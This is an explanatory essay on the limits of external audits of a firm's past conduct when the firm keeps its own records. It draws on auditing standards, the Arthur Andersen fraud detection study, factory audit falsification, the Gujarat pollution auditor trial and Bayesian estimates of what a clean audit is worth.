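# How far external audits can verify a firm's past when the firm keeps the records

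## What an external audit of past conduct rests on

An external audit is an examination by an outside party that ends in a stated conclusion about whether a firm's claims meet set criteria. The best-known kind is the audit of a company's annual accounts. The firm reports what it earned and owns, an accounting framework supplies the criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow it in all material respects ("material" means large or serious enough to sway the people who rely on the accounts). Outside parties also audit firms against environmental permits, money-laundering rules and safety law, and AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims. In each case, the conduct is over by the time the auditor looks at it, and the remaining evidence is mostly records, most of which the firm made.

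### Who hires the auditor, and for what

A firm normally pays for its own audit. Shareholders or a board committee usually appoint a listed company's auditor. In a private company, or for a compliance audit that is not legally required, the managers may choose the auditor. Regulators, lenders and courts sometimes order an audit, but the firm often still pays.

Being paid by the firm puts obvious pressure on an auditor, who also depends on the firm for access. Under AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), Australia's version of the international standard on the purpose of an audit, an audit proceeds on the premise that management has accepted responsibility for preparing the accounts, running the internal controls behind them (the firm's own checks, such as a second signature on large payments), handing over all the relevant information it is aware of, and letting the auditor speak to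 anyone in the firm. The audit therefore starts from a promise by the party being examined. An auditor who finds that managers have broken this promise can decline to give an opinion or resign, but has no power to search the firm.

Accountants also do work that outsiders easily mistake for an audit. In a limited review, the accountant mostly questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures, and does little testing of the underlying documents. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree beforehand on a list of tests, such as comparing forty invoices with the ledger. The accountant then reports the results of each test and leaves any overall conclusion to the reader.

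A forensic investigation starts from a suspicion and tries to establish what happened and who did it, usually for a board, a regulator or a court. Investigators may copy hard drives, recover deleted files and question people about particular days, but powers of search come from the law, and a private investigator has no more of them than an auditor. In an audit, by contrast, auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, and they are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, according to AUASB. The new fraud standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), does not require auditors to run tests designed specifically to find forged or altered documents. They must look further once something gives them cause for doubt. The standard describes what forensic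 specialists might add to an audit team, but their presence does not turn the audit into an investigation.

These engagements also differ in how much confidence they justify. A full financial audit aims at reasonable assurance, and the auditor states positively that the accounts give a true and fair view. This assurance is high but not absolute because most audit evidence is, in the AUASB's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive". A review gives limited assurance, a lower level, usually worded as "nothing came to our attention". The reviewer checks less than an auditor would, so finding nothing is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. A forensic report may be very strong evidence about the events it covers but worthless as a guide to the rest of the firm.

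### Evidence, existence and completeness

Audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, whether it comes from the firm's books or from elsewhere. In *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. Managers' answers to questions count as evidence, but ordinarily aren't enough on their own to show that there is no material misstatement. Missing information can also count, such as a refusal to sign a requested statement. When the firm itself produced the information, the auditor has to judge whether it is reliable enough to use, if necessary by testing its accuracy and completeness.

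Two of the claims that an auditor tests matter most for a firm's past. Existence is the claim that what the record shows actually happened or exists. Completeness is the claim that everything that happened is in the record. A test of one can be useless for the other. XRB gives the example of money that a firm owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the firm has overstated its debts can pick debts from the ledger and check them. If the auditor suspects that the firm has understated them, this check won't help, because the missing debts are not in the ledger. The auditor has to look instead at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery notes that match no entry.

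Completeness is harder to test than existence. An auditor can test existence by drawing items from a list the firm supplies, but there is no list of what is missing. AUASB concedes that an auditor cannot be certain of having all the relevant information, even after taking steps to obtain it.

### Error, fraud and management override

The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. An unintentional misstatement, such as a clerk typing 91 for 19, is an error. Auditors do not rule on whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense. When a figure depends on judgement, such as an estimate of future losses, they may also be unable to tell whether a misstatement was deliberate.

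The distinction between error and fraud matters because an honest mistake usually leaves behind the evidence needed to correct it. If a clerk enters 19 as 91 in the ledger, the invoice still reads 19, and anyone who compares the two will see the mistake. Someone committing fraud has a reason to change the invoice as well. The IAASB therefore treats fraud as harder to detect than error, and cautions that procedures that detect error may not detect fraud. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have complained that, as a result, auditors tend to concentrate on the risks of error and overlook those of fraud, and the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns them against doing so.

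Fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by their staff, because managers can often order someone to switch off the controls that staff have to get past. Management override is managers' use of their authority to get round the firm's controls, including those over records. The techniques IAASB lists include fictitious entries, omitted or delayed transactions, altered records, altered versions of reports that would have revealed a problem, and the exploitation of weak controls over computer event logs. Auditors must treat override as a risk in every audit, however honest the managers seem. They must test entries and late adjustments in the ledger, gather evidence that the set of entries they were given is complete, review how earlier estimates turned out, and ask about the business reasons for unusual transactions. The revised rules apply to periods beginning on or after 15 December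 2026, and in New Zealand XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 240* (2025) gives them the force of secondary legislation.

A firm's custody of its records creates a problem beyond ordinary sloppiness, because people in the firm can override the controls over those records. Auditors trust internal records more when these controls work well, but the people who can override them are often the people whose conduct the records describe. The auditor's reason for trusting the records then depends partly on the honesty of the people being examined, which the records were supposed to help establish.

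Auditors seem right not to presume fraud when they check the yearly accounts of thousands of ordinary companies. Most managers do not forge their books, and AUASB points out that no auditor could finish in reasonable time, or at reasonable cost, by assuming that everything is fraudulent until proven otherwise. This approach is much less convincing when the audit is about the managers' own past conduct, because the managers then have both a motive to shape the evidence and the means to do it.

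### Three ways a history can be wrong

Suppose a company stores frozen food for supermarkets and must log the temperature of every room twice a day. Its log can mislead an auditor in three ways.

An entry can be false from the start. For example, a technician might write down −20 °C one morning in March for a room that nobody visited. To catch this, the auditor does a test of existence, starting from the entry and looking for the event behind it. The auditor might check whether the technician's door pass opened the room that morning.

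A firm's records can omit an event. If a compressor fails overnight and the shift manager leaves the failure out of the log, the auditor could check every entry and still not learn of it. To test the log for completeness, the auditor has to start from other evidence, such as a repair firm's invoice or a supermarket's complaint about thawed stock, and check whether the log has a matching entry.

A true record can change or disappear later. Suppose the log correctly shows −9 °C in August, and a manager changes it to −19 °C before the audit. The door pass will not reveal the change, since the technician really did visit the room. The auditor needs an earlier copy of the entry or some trace of the edit. IAASB's warning signs include serial numbers out of sequence and electronic documents last edited after they were supposedly final. If the manager instead deletes the August page, the log looks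 much as if nobody had ever written it, though the deletion may leave a gap in the numbering or a copy in a backup. Innocent routines can also destroy records. XRB notes that some electronic information becomes irretrievable after a set period, so an auditor may have to ask the firm to keep it.

Each fault needs a different test, and a clean result on one test is very little evidence about the other faults. Comparing the log with last year's backup would expose the August alteration but not the invented reading from March, which is false in both copies. Faults can also occur together. A manager who wants to hide the compressor failure will probably leave out the breakdown and enter normal readings for that night, so that there is no gap for an auditor to question.

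### The audit risk formula

Auditors plan how much testing to do with the help of a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. *AS 1101* (2010), a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, divides this risk into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before considering controls. Control risk is the risk that the firm's controls fail to prevent or detect the misstatement in time. Detection risk, the only part the auditor can change, is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss the misstatement.

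The standard calls audit risk a "function" of the other risks but gives no equation. Professionals commonly express the relationship as multiplication. For example, TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* describes the risk of misstatement as the product of inherent and control risk. AUASB treats a mathematical model as optional and regards risk assessment as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement.

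Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 40%, and wants audit risk no higher than 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%, so the auditor plans enough testing to catch three out of four material misstatements.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one describes the misstatements that got past the previous stage, so detection risk has to mean the chance of missing a misstatement that the controls failed to stop. An auditor who estimates each factor separately and then multiplies them assumes that the misstatements that get past the controls are no harder to find than any others. Collusion among managers makes that assumption false. In a hypothetical 1,000 audits with the same percentages, 500 firms begin with a material misstatement. In 400 of them it is an honest error, and in the other 100 the managers are colluding. Controls stop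 75% of the errors and none of the frauds. The auditor's tests then miss 10% of the remaining errors but 85% of the frauds, because the managers have prepared the papers to pass.

| | Honest errors | Frauds by colluding managers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Left after the firm's controls | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Left after the auditor's tests | 10 | 85 | 95 |

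Across all 500 misstatements, control risk is still 40% and detection risk is still 25%, as planned, so the formula predicts that 50 audits in 1,000 will end with an undetected misstatement. The true number is 95, and 85 of those are frauds. If all 500 misstatements had been honest errors, only 12 or 13 audits in 1,000 would have ended with one undetected, well within the 5% target. Collusion among managers raises the rate to 9.5%, nearly twice the target, and these frauds are the cases an audit of past conduct most needs to catch.

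Real cases are likely to be more complicated, because one cause can raise all three risks at once. A firm short of money gives its managers a motive to misstate results, which raises inherent risk. The same managers can override the controls, and, as IAASB observes, collusion can lead an auditor to find false evidence persuasive. The managers can also distort the auditor's estimates of these risks. Suppose they produce a file of signed-off checks that leads the auditor to lower the estimate of control risk from 40% to 20%. Under the formula, the auditor can now accept a detection risk of 50%, and so does less testing because of a file that the managers may have made up.

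A cautious auditor can set control risk at 100%, refusing to rely on any control that managers could override. With the same inherent risk and the same target, detection risk must then fall to 10%. But in the example the tests missed 85% of the frauds because the papers were false. Checking more of the same papers will not lower that rate to 10%, so the auditor needs evidence the managers had no chance to shape.

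## How often audits catch false records

The invented auditors in the last example missed 85% of the frauds. Real miss rates are hard to measure because lists of known cases leave out the frauds nobody noticed. Some researchers have studied an episode in which many companies suddenly came under much closer scrutiny, and counted how much more fraud was found. Others have traced exposed frauds back to whoever noticed them first, or have sent a second team to repeat an auditor's measurements. None of these methods gives exactly the number an auditor needs, which is the chance that a particular audit would have found false records at a particular firm if there were any.

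### Inferring hidden fraud from the collapse of Arthur Andersen

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the scrutiny that followed the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of all large US listed companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal that autumn led to Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to closely examine the accounts they were taking over. Journalists, directors and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

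Suppose that 10 in every 100 companies are committing fraud, whoever audits them. If the extra scrutiny exposes every fraud at the former Andersen clients, 10 in 100 of those companies get caught. If only 3 in 100 of the other companies get caught over the same period, ordinary scrutiny must be exposing three frauds in ten. Nobody has to observe a hidden fraud to work this out. The estimate needs only the two rates of exposure:

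chance of detection in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other firms ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies before the collapse, and that the scrutiny afterwards exposed all the fraud they had committed.

Dyck and his co-authors compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so the extra scrutiny that followed could not have deterred anyone from starting this misconduct. They measured misconduct in four ways, and the counts below follow from their reported totals and ratios.

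| Measure of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |
| Securities fraud class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |

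The researchers put most trust in the first two measures. New auditors were well placed to find bad accounting but were unlikely to discover, for example, that a client had fixed prices with a competitor and hidden it from shareholders. Pooling the first two measures gives their best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. The claim that only a third of corporate frauds come to light comes from this estimate.

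In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that eventually led to a class action. If these companies were a third of all those committing fraud, the true figure is about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. All of these frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before any court reached a verdict.

The 10% estimate is less certain than it looks, because it divides the number of class actions by a detection rate that comes mostly from restatements, which aren't necessarily frauds. Using the detection rate for class actions, 0.47, would put the prevalence of fraud at 7.2%. The researchers prefer the lower detection rate because the extra scrutiny probably missed many of the frauds that lead to class actions, but that choice raises the estimate by nearly three percentage points. The interval of 7% to 14% appears to allow only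 for statistical error in the detection rate, not for the possibility that one of the assumptions is wrong.

Andersen's reputation makes the first assumption sound doubtful. Dyck and colleagues tested it by comparing the two groups over 1998–2000 on eight measures, including two statistical scores that other researchers had designed to detect manipulated accounts. Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They did carry more debt, and more of them were in utilities and communications, so the researchers also recalculated their estimates leaving out one industry at a time. The estimate for restatements stayed between 0.31 and 0.37. The estimate for frauds that auditors exposed doubled to 0.59 without communications and transport companies, which is not surprising because it depends on only seven cases at former Andersen clients.

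The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special attention had presumably faded. If Andersen had simply attracted dishonest clients, more of its clients' frauds should have continued to surface. But the two groups had similar rates of restatements and SEC enforcement. Class actions were still more common among the former Andersen clients, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

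The second assumption, that the scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients, is almost certainly false. About a quarter of those clients followed their audit partner to a new accounting firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud, the normal chance of detection falls from 33% to about 26%. But if Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as fraudulent as other companies, the normal chance of detection would be about 50%. One third is therefore an upper limit only if the first assumption holds and the two groups were equally honest to begin with.

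Other methods give similar or larger estimates. The researchers cite a survey in which chief financial officers estimated that 18% of companies misrepresent their performance, and statistical models that estimate the rate of accounting fraud at 10% to 18%. One model with a much broader definition estimates that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is discovered, so the estimates depend a good deal on what researchers count.

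### Who notices first

In the Andersen study, a fraud counts as detected if it came to light by any route. The one-third figure therefore includes frauds exposed by journalists, regulators, short sellers and disgruntled employees as well as auditors, so the share caught by auditors alone must be smaller.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), gives some idea of how much smaller. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and read around 800 news articles about each to identify who prompted its exposure. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the whistleblower.

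In about 30% of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Others exposed the remaining 152. Of these, auditors exposed 16 (10.5%), employees 17%, short sellers 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 7% of all the cases.

This is a poor result for people who had access to the books every year. The reason is probably partly commercial. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors of fraudulent companies where someone else raised the alarm. Some auditors also saw detecting fraud as outside their job. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who described an audit as an attestation based on information "that the company itself provides".

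The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after October 2002, when US standard-setters approved a tougher standard on fraud. The Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals had frightened the profession by then, and new auditors were still going through the accounts of Andersen's former clients, so the standard does not explain the whole rise. The share may also have risen partly because other people were finding less fraud. Even so, the increase suggests that many auditors could have exposed more fraud than they did.

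In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), external audits uncovered an even smaller share of frauds, about 2%. The survey covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit came next with 15%, then management review with 13%.

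The survey covers only detected cases, so nobody can calculate from it how many frauds external auditors missed. About 90% of the cases involved stealing or misusing an employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial in a large company's accounts, so an auditor could follow every standard and still miss a fraud of that size. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well auditors detect false results at listed companies.

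The survey is more useful on how people hide fraud, because the investigators had seen the documents:

| What the perpetrator did to documents | Physical | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Created false ones | 39% of cases | 28% |
| Altered genuine ones | 33% | 28% |
| Destroyed or withheld them | 19% | 17% |

The categories overlap, since one person may forge an invoice, alter a receipt and delete an email in the same fraud. Only 11% of the perpetrators did not try to conceal what they had done. False, altered and missing records are all common among detected frauds, but the proportions may differ among undetected ones, because a careful forgery is less likely than a clumsy one to appear in the survey.

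ACFE also found that frauds by owners and executives typically ran for 23 months before anyone noticed, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. One would expect such a gap if executives were better able to override controls and hide documents from auditors, though they may also commit kinds of fraud that take longer to surface.

### Factory audits that rest on bad records

Clothing brands hire auditors to check that their suppliers' factories pay legal wages, limit working hours and keep the buildings safe. Much of the evidence is timesheets and payroll records that the factories keep. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, and his co-authors have studied how reliable these records are for auditors. According to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, more than half of 31,652 audits in China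 and India over seven years were based on falsified or unreliable information. Kuruvilla's 2021 study covered more than 40,000 audits in 12 countries and found the same problem in 45% of them, according to AsiaGlobal Online.

The unreliable audits recorded shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones did. A brand that believed every audit would therefore have tended to prefer factories that had deceived its auditors to those that had shown their real records.

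These percentages do not measure the rate of undetected forgery. An audit counted as unreliable only if somebody realised that the information was bad, so an audit based on perfectly faked timesheets would have counted as reliable. The unreliable records also include some that are merely sloppy. The research does establish that a very large number of audits produced results despite recognisably bad evidence. According to AsiaGlobal Online, this happens partly because auditors have little power to investigate suspected deception and the factory often pays them.

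Human Rights Watch describes how suppliers prepare for an audit visit by coaching workers on what to say, hiding children they employ illegally, and keeping double books, with one set of records for running the factory and another for auditors. Announcing the visit in advance makes all of this easier. Checking more timesheets hardly helps against double books, because the auditors' set is false but consistent throughout. The auditor has to learn that the other set exists or find evidence from outside both sets, such as the account of a worker willing to talk away from the factory.

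The number of violations an audit reports also depends on who conducts it. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. Factories are unlikely to behave better whenever a poorly trained team is due, so the less trained teams were probably missing violations or leaving them out of their reports.

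### Auditors who report falsely

An audit can also fail without any forgery by the firm, if the auditor chooses not to report the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this, from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the state regulator.

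The researchers worked with the regulator to leave about half of 473 plants under the existing system and change the rules for the rest. Under the new rules, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more. Towards the end of that year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning their auditors.

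Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Auditors had apparently recorded numbers low enough to pass but high enough to look real. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

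Some auditors may not have measured anything. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held up when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under each, so better auditors moving to the new system can't explain the result. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial doesn't show whether the random assignment, the money or the back-checks mattered most. Some auditors still misreported under the new rules. At plants under those rules, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

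The Gujarat trial is about false reports by auditors, not forged records kept by firms. The auditors took the readings themselves, or pretended to, and the false readings came from them. Better pay and random assignment would make an auditor more willing to report a forged logbook but no better at recognising one. The result therefore points to a type of audit failure that the audit risk formula does not cover, in which the auditor notices that a firm's records are false but does not report it.

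The researchers could measure the lying only because the chimneys were still in use, so a second team could repeat the reading within days. Conduct that ended two years ago usually can't be measured again, so checking the record requires independent evidence of the event, if any survives.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean audit should make fraud seem less likely, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows by how much. If 100 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud, and auditors expose a third of frauds and never accuse an honest company, they will expose about 33 frauds and miss 67. The 900 honest companies will also pass, so 67 of the 967 companies with clean results will be fraudulent. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of fraud from 10% to 6.9% (67 ÷ 967).

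The clean result has brought the probability down from 10% to 6.9%, which is a modest return for a full examination. A quick way to get the same answer is to work with odds:

odds of fraud after a clean result = odds before × chance of missing a fraud

Here the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by two thirds gives 2 to 27, which is again 6.9%.

One third, however, was the rate at which everyone together exposed fraud. If the chance of detection is instead set at the auditors' own share, 10.5%, the probability of fraud after a clean audit is 9.0%. Even 10.5% overstates the auditors' chance of detecting fraud, because it is their share of the frauds exposed by somebody outside the company's own governance, and most frauds never came to light. If a third of all frauds come to light and auditors expose 10.5% of those, they expose 3.5% of all frauds, and a clean audit lowers the probability only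 to 9.7%.

The next table repeats the calculation for a firm that is under serious suspicion, with a starting probability of 50%.

| Chance that the audit exposes a fraud | Probability of fraud after a clean result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| 10.5% | 9.0% | 47.2% |
| 33% | 6.9% | 40% |
| 91% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The last row shows how good an audit would have to be to reduce the probability of fraud from 10% to 1%. If the probability started at 50%, the same audit would still leave a one-in-twelve chance of fraud. People often order audits of past conduct after an accusation, when the starting probability is well above average.

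These results are illustrations and don't give the probability that a particular audited firm is honest. The one-third figure includes newspaper stories and lawsuits, which aren't part of any audit. The auditors' share counts only the frauds that auditors exposed first. It leaves out a fraud that a journalist published in February even if an auditor would have found it in March, so it may understate what auditors can do. The share also mixes routine audits with the few in which auditors already suspected fraud and were looking for it.

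Large listed companies must have an audit every year, and most of the frauds behind the starting figure of 10% had presumably got past at least one. The 10% is therefore already close to the rate of fraud among companies that have passed an audit, and reducing it for a clean annual audit counts the same audit twice. The calculation makes more sense for an additional examination, such as a special audit by a different firm.

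Some frauds are also harder to find than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 frauds are clumsy and 50 are skilful, and that an audit catches 60% of the clumsy ones but only 6% of the skilful ones. It catches 33 in all, as before. Of the 67 that remain, 47 are skilful, so a second audit of the same quality would catch only about 15, or 22%. If the second auditor looks at the same forged papers, the audit may catch almost none. Multiplying the odds again for each year therefore greatly overstates how reassuring several years of clean audits are.

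### Do audits work by deterrence?

Counting exposed frauds may miss most of the benefit of auditing. A manager who expects an audit may decide not to falsify anything, and auditors can have errors corrected before the accounts are published, without outsiders hearing about it. Dyck and colleagues concede that their list of cases leaves out frauds that never happened and frauds that somebody stopped before they became public. If audits mostly work in these ways, the auditors' 10.5% understates the value of audits, perhaps greatly.

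The Gujarat trial provides some good evidence for deterrence. Average pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

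Duflo and colleagues compared honest audits with corrupt ones rather than with no audits. The plants under the old system also had annual audits, and 44% of their back-check readings were over the limit. Audits evidently did little to deter these managers when they could choose the auditor and expect a convenient number. The plants that cleaned up had auditors whose work could be checked against a physical measurement. A manager who is confident of fooling the auditor with false records has less reason to worry about an audit.

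In the fraud examiners' survey, organisations that used surprise audits lost about half as much to fraud as those that didn't, and found frauds in about half the time. Surprise audits may limit the damage, but organisations that use them probably have other good controls as well. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the comparison can't show how many people surprise audits deter from fraud altogether.

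The claim about early corrections is harder to test, because the corrections leave little public trace. Restatements do show errors that got past the auditor, since a company restates accounts it has already published. In an average year, some 13.5% of large companies in the Andersen study published accounts that they later restated for reasons other than clerical error. Dyck and colleagues divide this by their detection rate and estimate that 41% were misreporting, though they caution that much of it may have been inconsequential. Auditors may well have corrected many more errors before publication, but they let through enough that a reader couldn't assume the corrections were complete.

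If deterrence is as powerful as its defenders believe, it is a good reason to require audits, but it does not make a clean report on one company any more informative. The 10% estimate comes from companies that knew an auditor would visit every year, so it counts only the frauds that deterrence did not prevent. The managers responsible expected an audit, and the chance of catching them depends on how well the auditor can detect deception that was prepared with an audit in mind.

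Deterrence matters even less when nobody expected an outsider to examine the conduct being audited. An audit that a board orders in 2026 cannot have discouraged a manager from falsifying a log in 2024 unless the manager expected an audit. It may, however, give that manager a reason to alter the log before the auditor arrives.

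## Grading evidence by its source and who has held it

A manager who has time to alter a log before the audit may also have time to alter the papers that support it, so the auditor has to decide how far to trust each document. AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, and ISA 500, its international counterpart, both provide a rough ranking. Evidence from an independent outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the firm. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are better than copies. A firm's internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work.

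These are rules of thumb. In the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB explains its latest changes to AS 1105 and calls the items on its list examples of factors that may affect reliability. There is a good reason for each rule, but each fails in some cases that matter for an audit of past conduct.

### Why the rules work and where they fail

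Outsiders usually gain less than the firm from a false record, and managers can't order them to change one. That makes their records better evidence, unless they depend on the firm. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their outside pollution auditors, and many of the auditors' readings were false. The IAASB also warns that customers and suppliers may collude with a firm's staff to create fictitious transactions. An investor group asked the PCAOB to make auditors evaluate the reliability of digital information held outside the company. The Board declined to add a rule because AS 1105 already requires all audit evidence to be reliable.

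Direct evidence passes through fewer people, so an auditor who reads a thermometer does not have to trust whoever wrote the temperature down. But a firm can arrange what the auditor sees, as some clothing suppliers did when they hid child workers before an announced visit. A more basic limit is that today's reading is almost no evidence of the temperature last March. For a past event, the most direct evidence available is often a record that the auditor collects straight from someone outside the firm.

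Originals are better evidence than copies because copying gives someone a chance to change the content and can remove traces such as erased ink or a file's editing history. However, an invoice printed by a forger is also an original. A copy can also be more reliable than the original if it left the firm before someone altered the original. Suppose the cold-storage company from the earlier example emailed its August log to a supermarket on 1 September, and a manager changed −9 °C to −19 °C in October. Only the supermarket's copy would still show the correct temperature.

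Many electronic records have no clear original. Two commenters told the PCAOB that no original document exists when a customer's computer sends an order straight into a company's system. They suggested asking instead what form the information first took and how it had since been converted, copied or modified. The PCAOB kept its wording, which it considered consistent with that principle.

Good controls make internal records more reliable because they stop one person from quietly changing an entry. A system might require a personal login, store the old value whenever someone edits a field, and need a second person's approval. Managers may be able to bypass all of these controls. One technique on the IAASB's list is to use a shared login, so the system logs a change but not who made it. An auditor who tests forty ordinary entries and finds that the controls worked each time has learned very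 little about entries made on a night when a manager had the controls switched off.

In each case, the auditor needs to know who could have changed the record between the event and the audit, and whether any of them had a reason to. The standard ranking is only an approximate guide to this, which is good enough when nobody in particular is under suspicion. But when auditing managers' own conduct, the auditor needs a list of everyone who has held the record.

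### May auditors assume that records are genuine?

ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, used to include a sentence stating the traditional rule that auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. The IAASB deleted that sentence from the revised version. *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the IAASB's fact sheet on the revision, explains that the Board removed language that could undermine auditors' scepticism. The revision applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so a company that reports by calendar year will first be audited under it for its 2027 accounts.

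The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which supervises the IAASB's work, points out that the same sentence is still in the guidance attached to another international standard, ISA 200, which covers the overall purpose of an audit. According to PIOB (2026), this has raised concerns about how sceptical the standards require auditors to be, since some major recent scandals involved auditors' failures over falsified documents.

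Under ISA 240 (Revised), an auditor judging a record's authenticity may consider whether the supposed source produced or supplied the information, whether that source had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has improperly altered it since. Warning signs include an unexpected logo or address, a font that differs from the sender's other documents, and missing details that one would expect. When a record is doubtful, the auditor must investigate further, and the IAASB suggests asking managers about it, seeking confirmation directly from the third party, calling in an expert, or using software that checks a document's integrity.

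If the investigation finds a misstatement due to fraud, the auditor must also reconsider the evidence already collected and managers' assurances. One forged delivery note can therefore cast doubt on evidence about unrelated transactions, especially if the forgery required several people.

The revision adds duties that apply even when no document looks suspicious. Auditors must design tests that are not biased towards confirming what managers have told them. Before finishing, they must also consider whether their assessment of fraud risk still holds and whether they have enough evidence to address that risk. The Board adds that the inherent limits of an audit do not justify accepting evidence that is less than persuasive.

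These duties may make auditors more alert, but auditors still don't have to look for forgeries. One who notices no warning signs could check a document in much the same way in 2027 as in 2026, and a skilled forger will try to leave none. The standard also covers only audits of financial statements, so someone who hires an auditor to examine a firm's safety tests would have to write any duty to check authenticity into the contract.

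### Outside documents that arrive through the firm

Much of the outside evidence in an audit reaches the auditor through the firm. For example, a bank sends the firm a statement, and the firm passes it to the auditor as a PDF. The bank is a good source, but the firm has held the file and could have edited it.

The PCAOB addressed this problem in a new paragraph of AS 1105, numbered .10A, which applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. It covers information that a company received from outside and gives to the auditor in electronic form, such as bank statements, purchase orders and a carrier's shipping records. The auditor must take two steps:

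1. Find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including what changes the company made before handing it over.
2. Test the information for changes by the company and evaluate their effect, or test the company's controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor compares a customer's purchase order in the company's system with the order the customer originally submitted. If the company has only converted the date from European to US format, the information is still reliable. It may be unreliable if someone has changed the quantity or deleted the customer's details.

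The rule allows the auditor to make this comparison with either the version the company received or information obtained directly from the outside source. Information obtained directly is much stronger evidence. If the company also keeps the original purchase order, a manager who altered the figures in the system may have altered that file to match.

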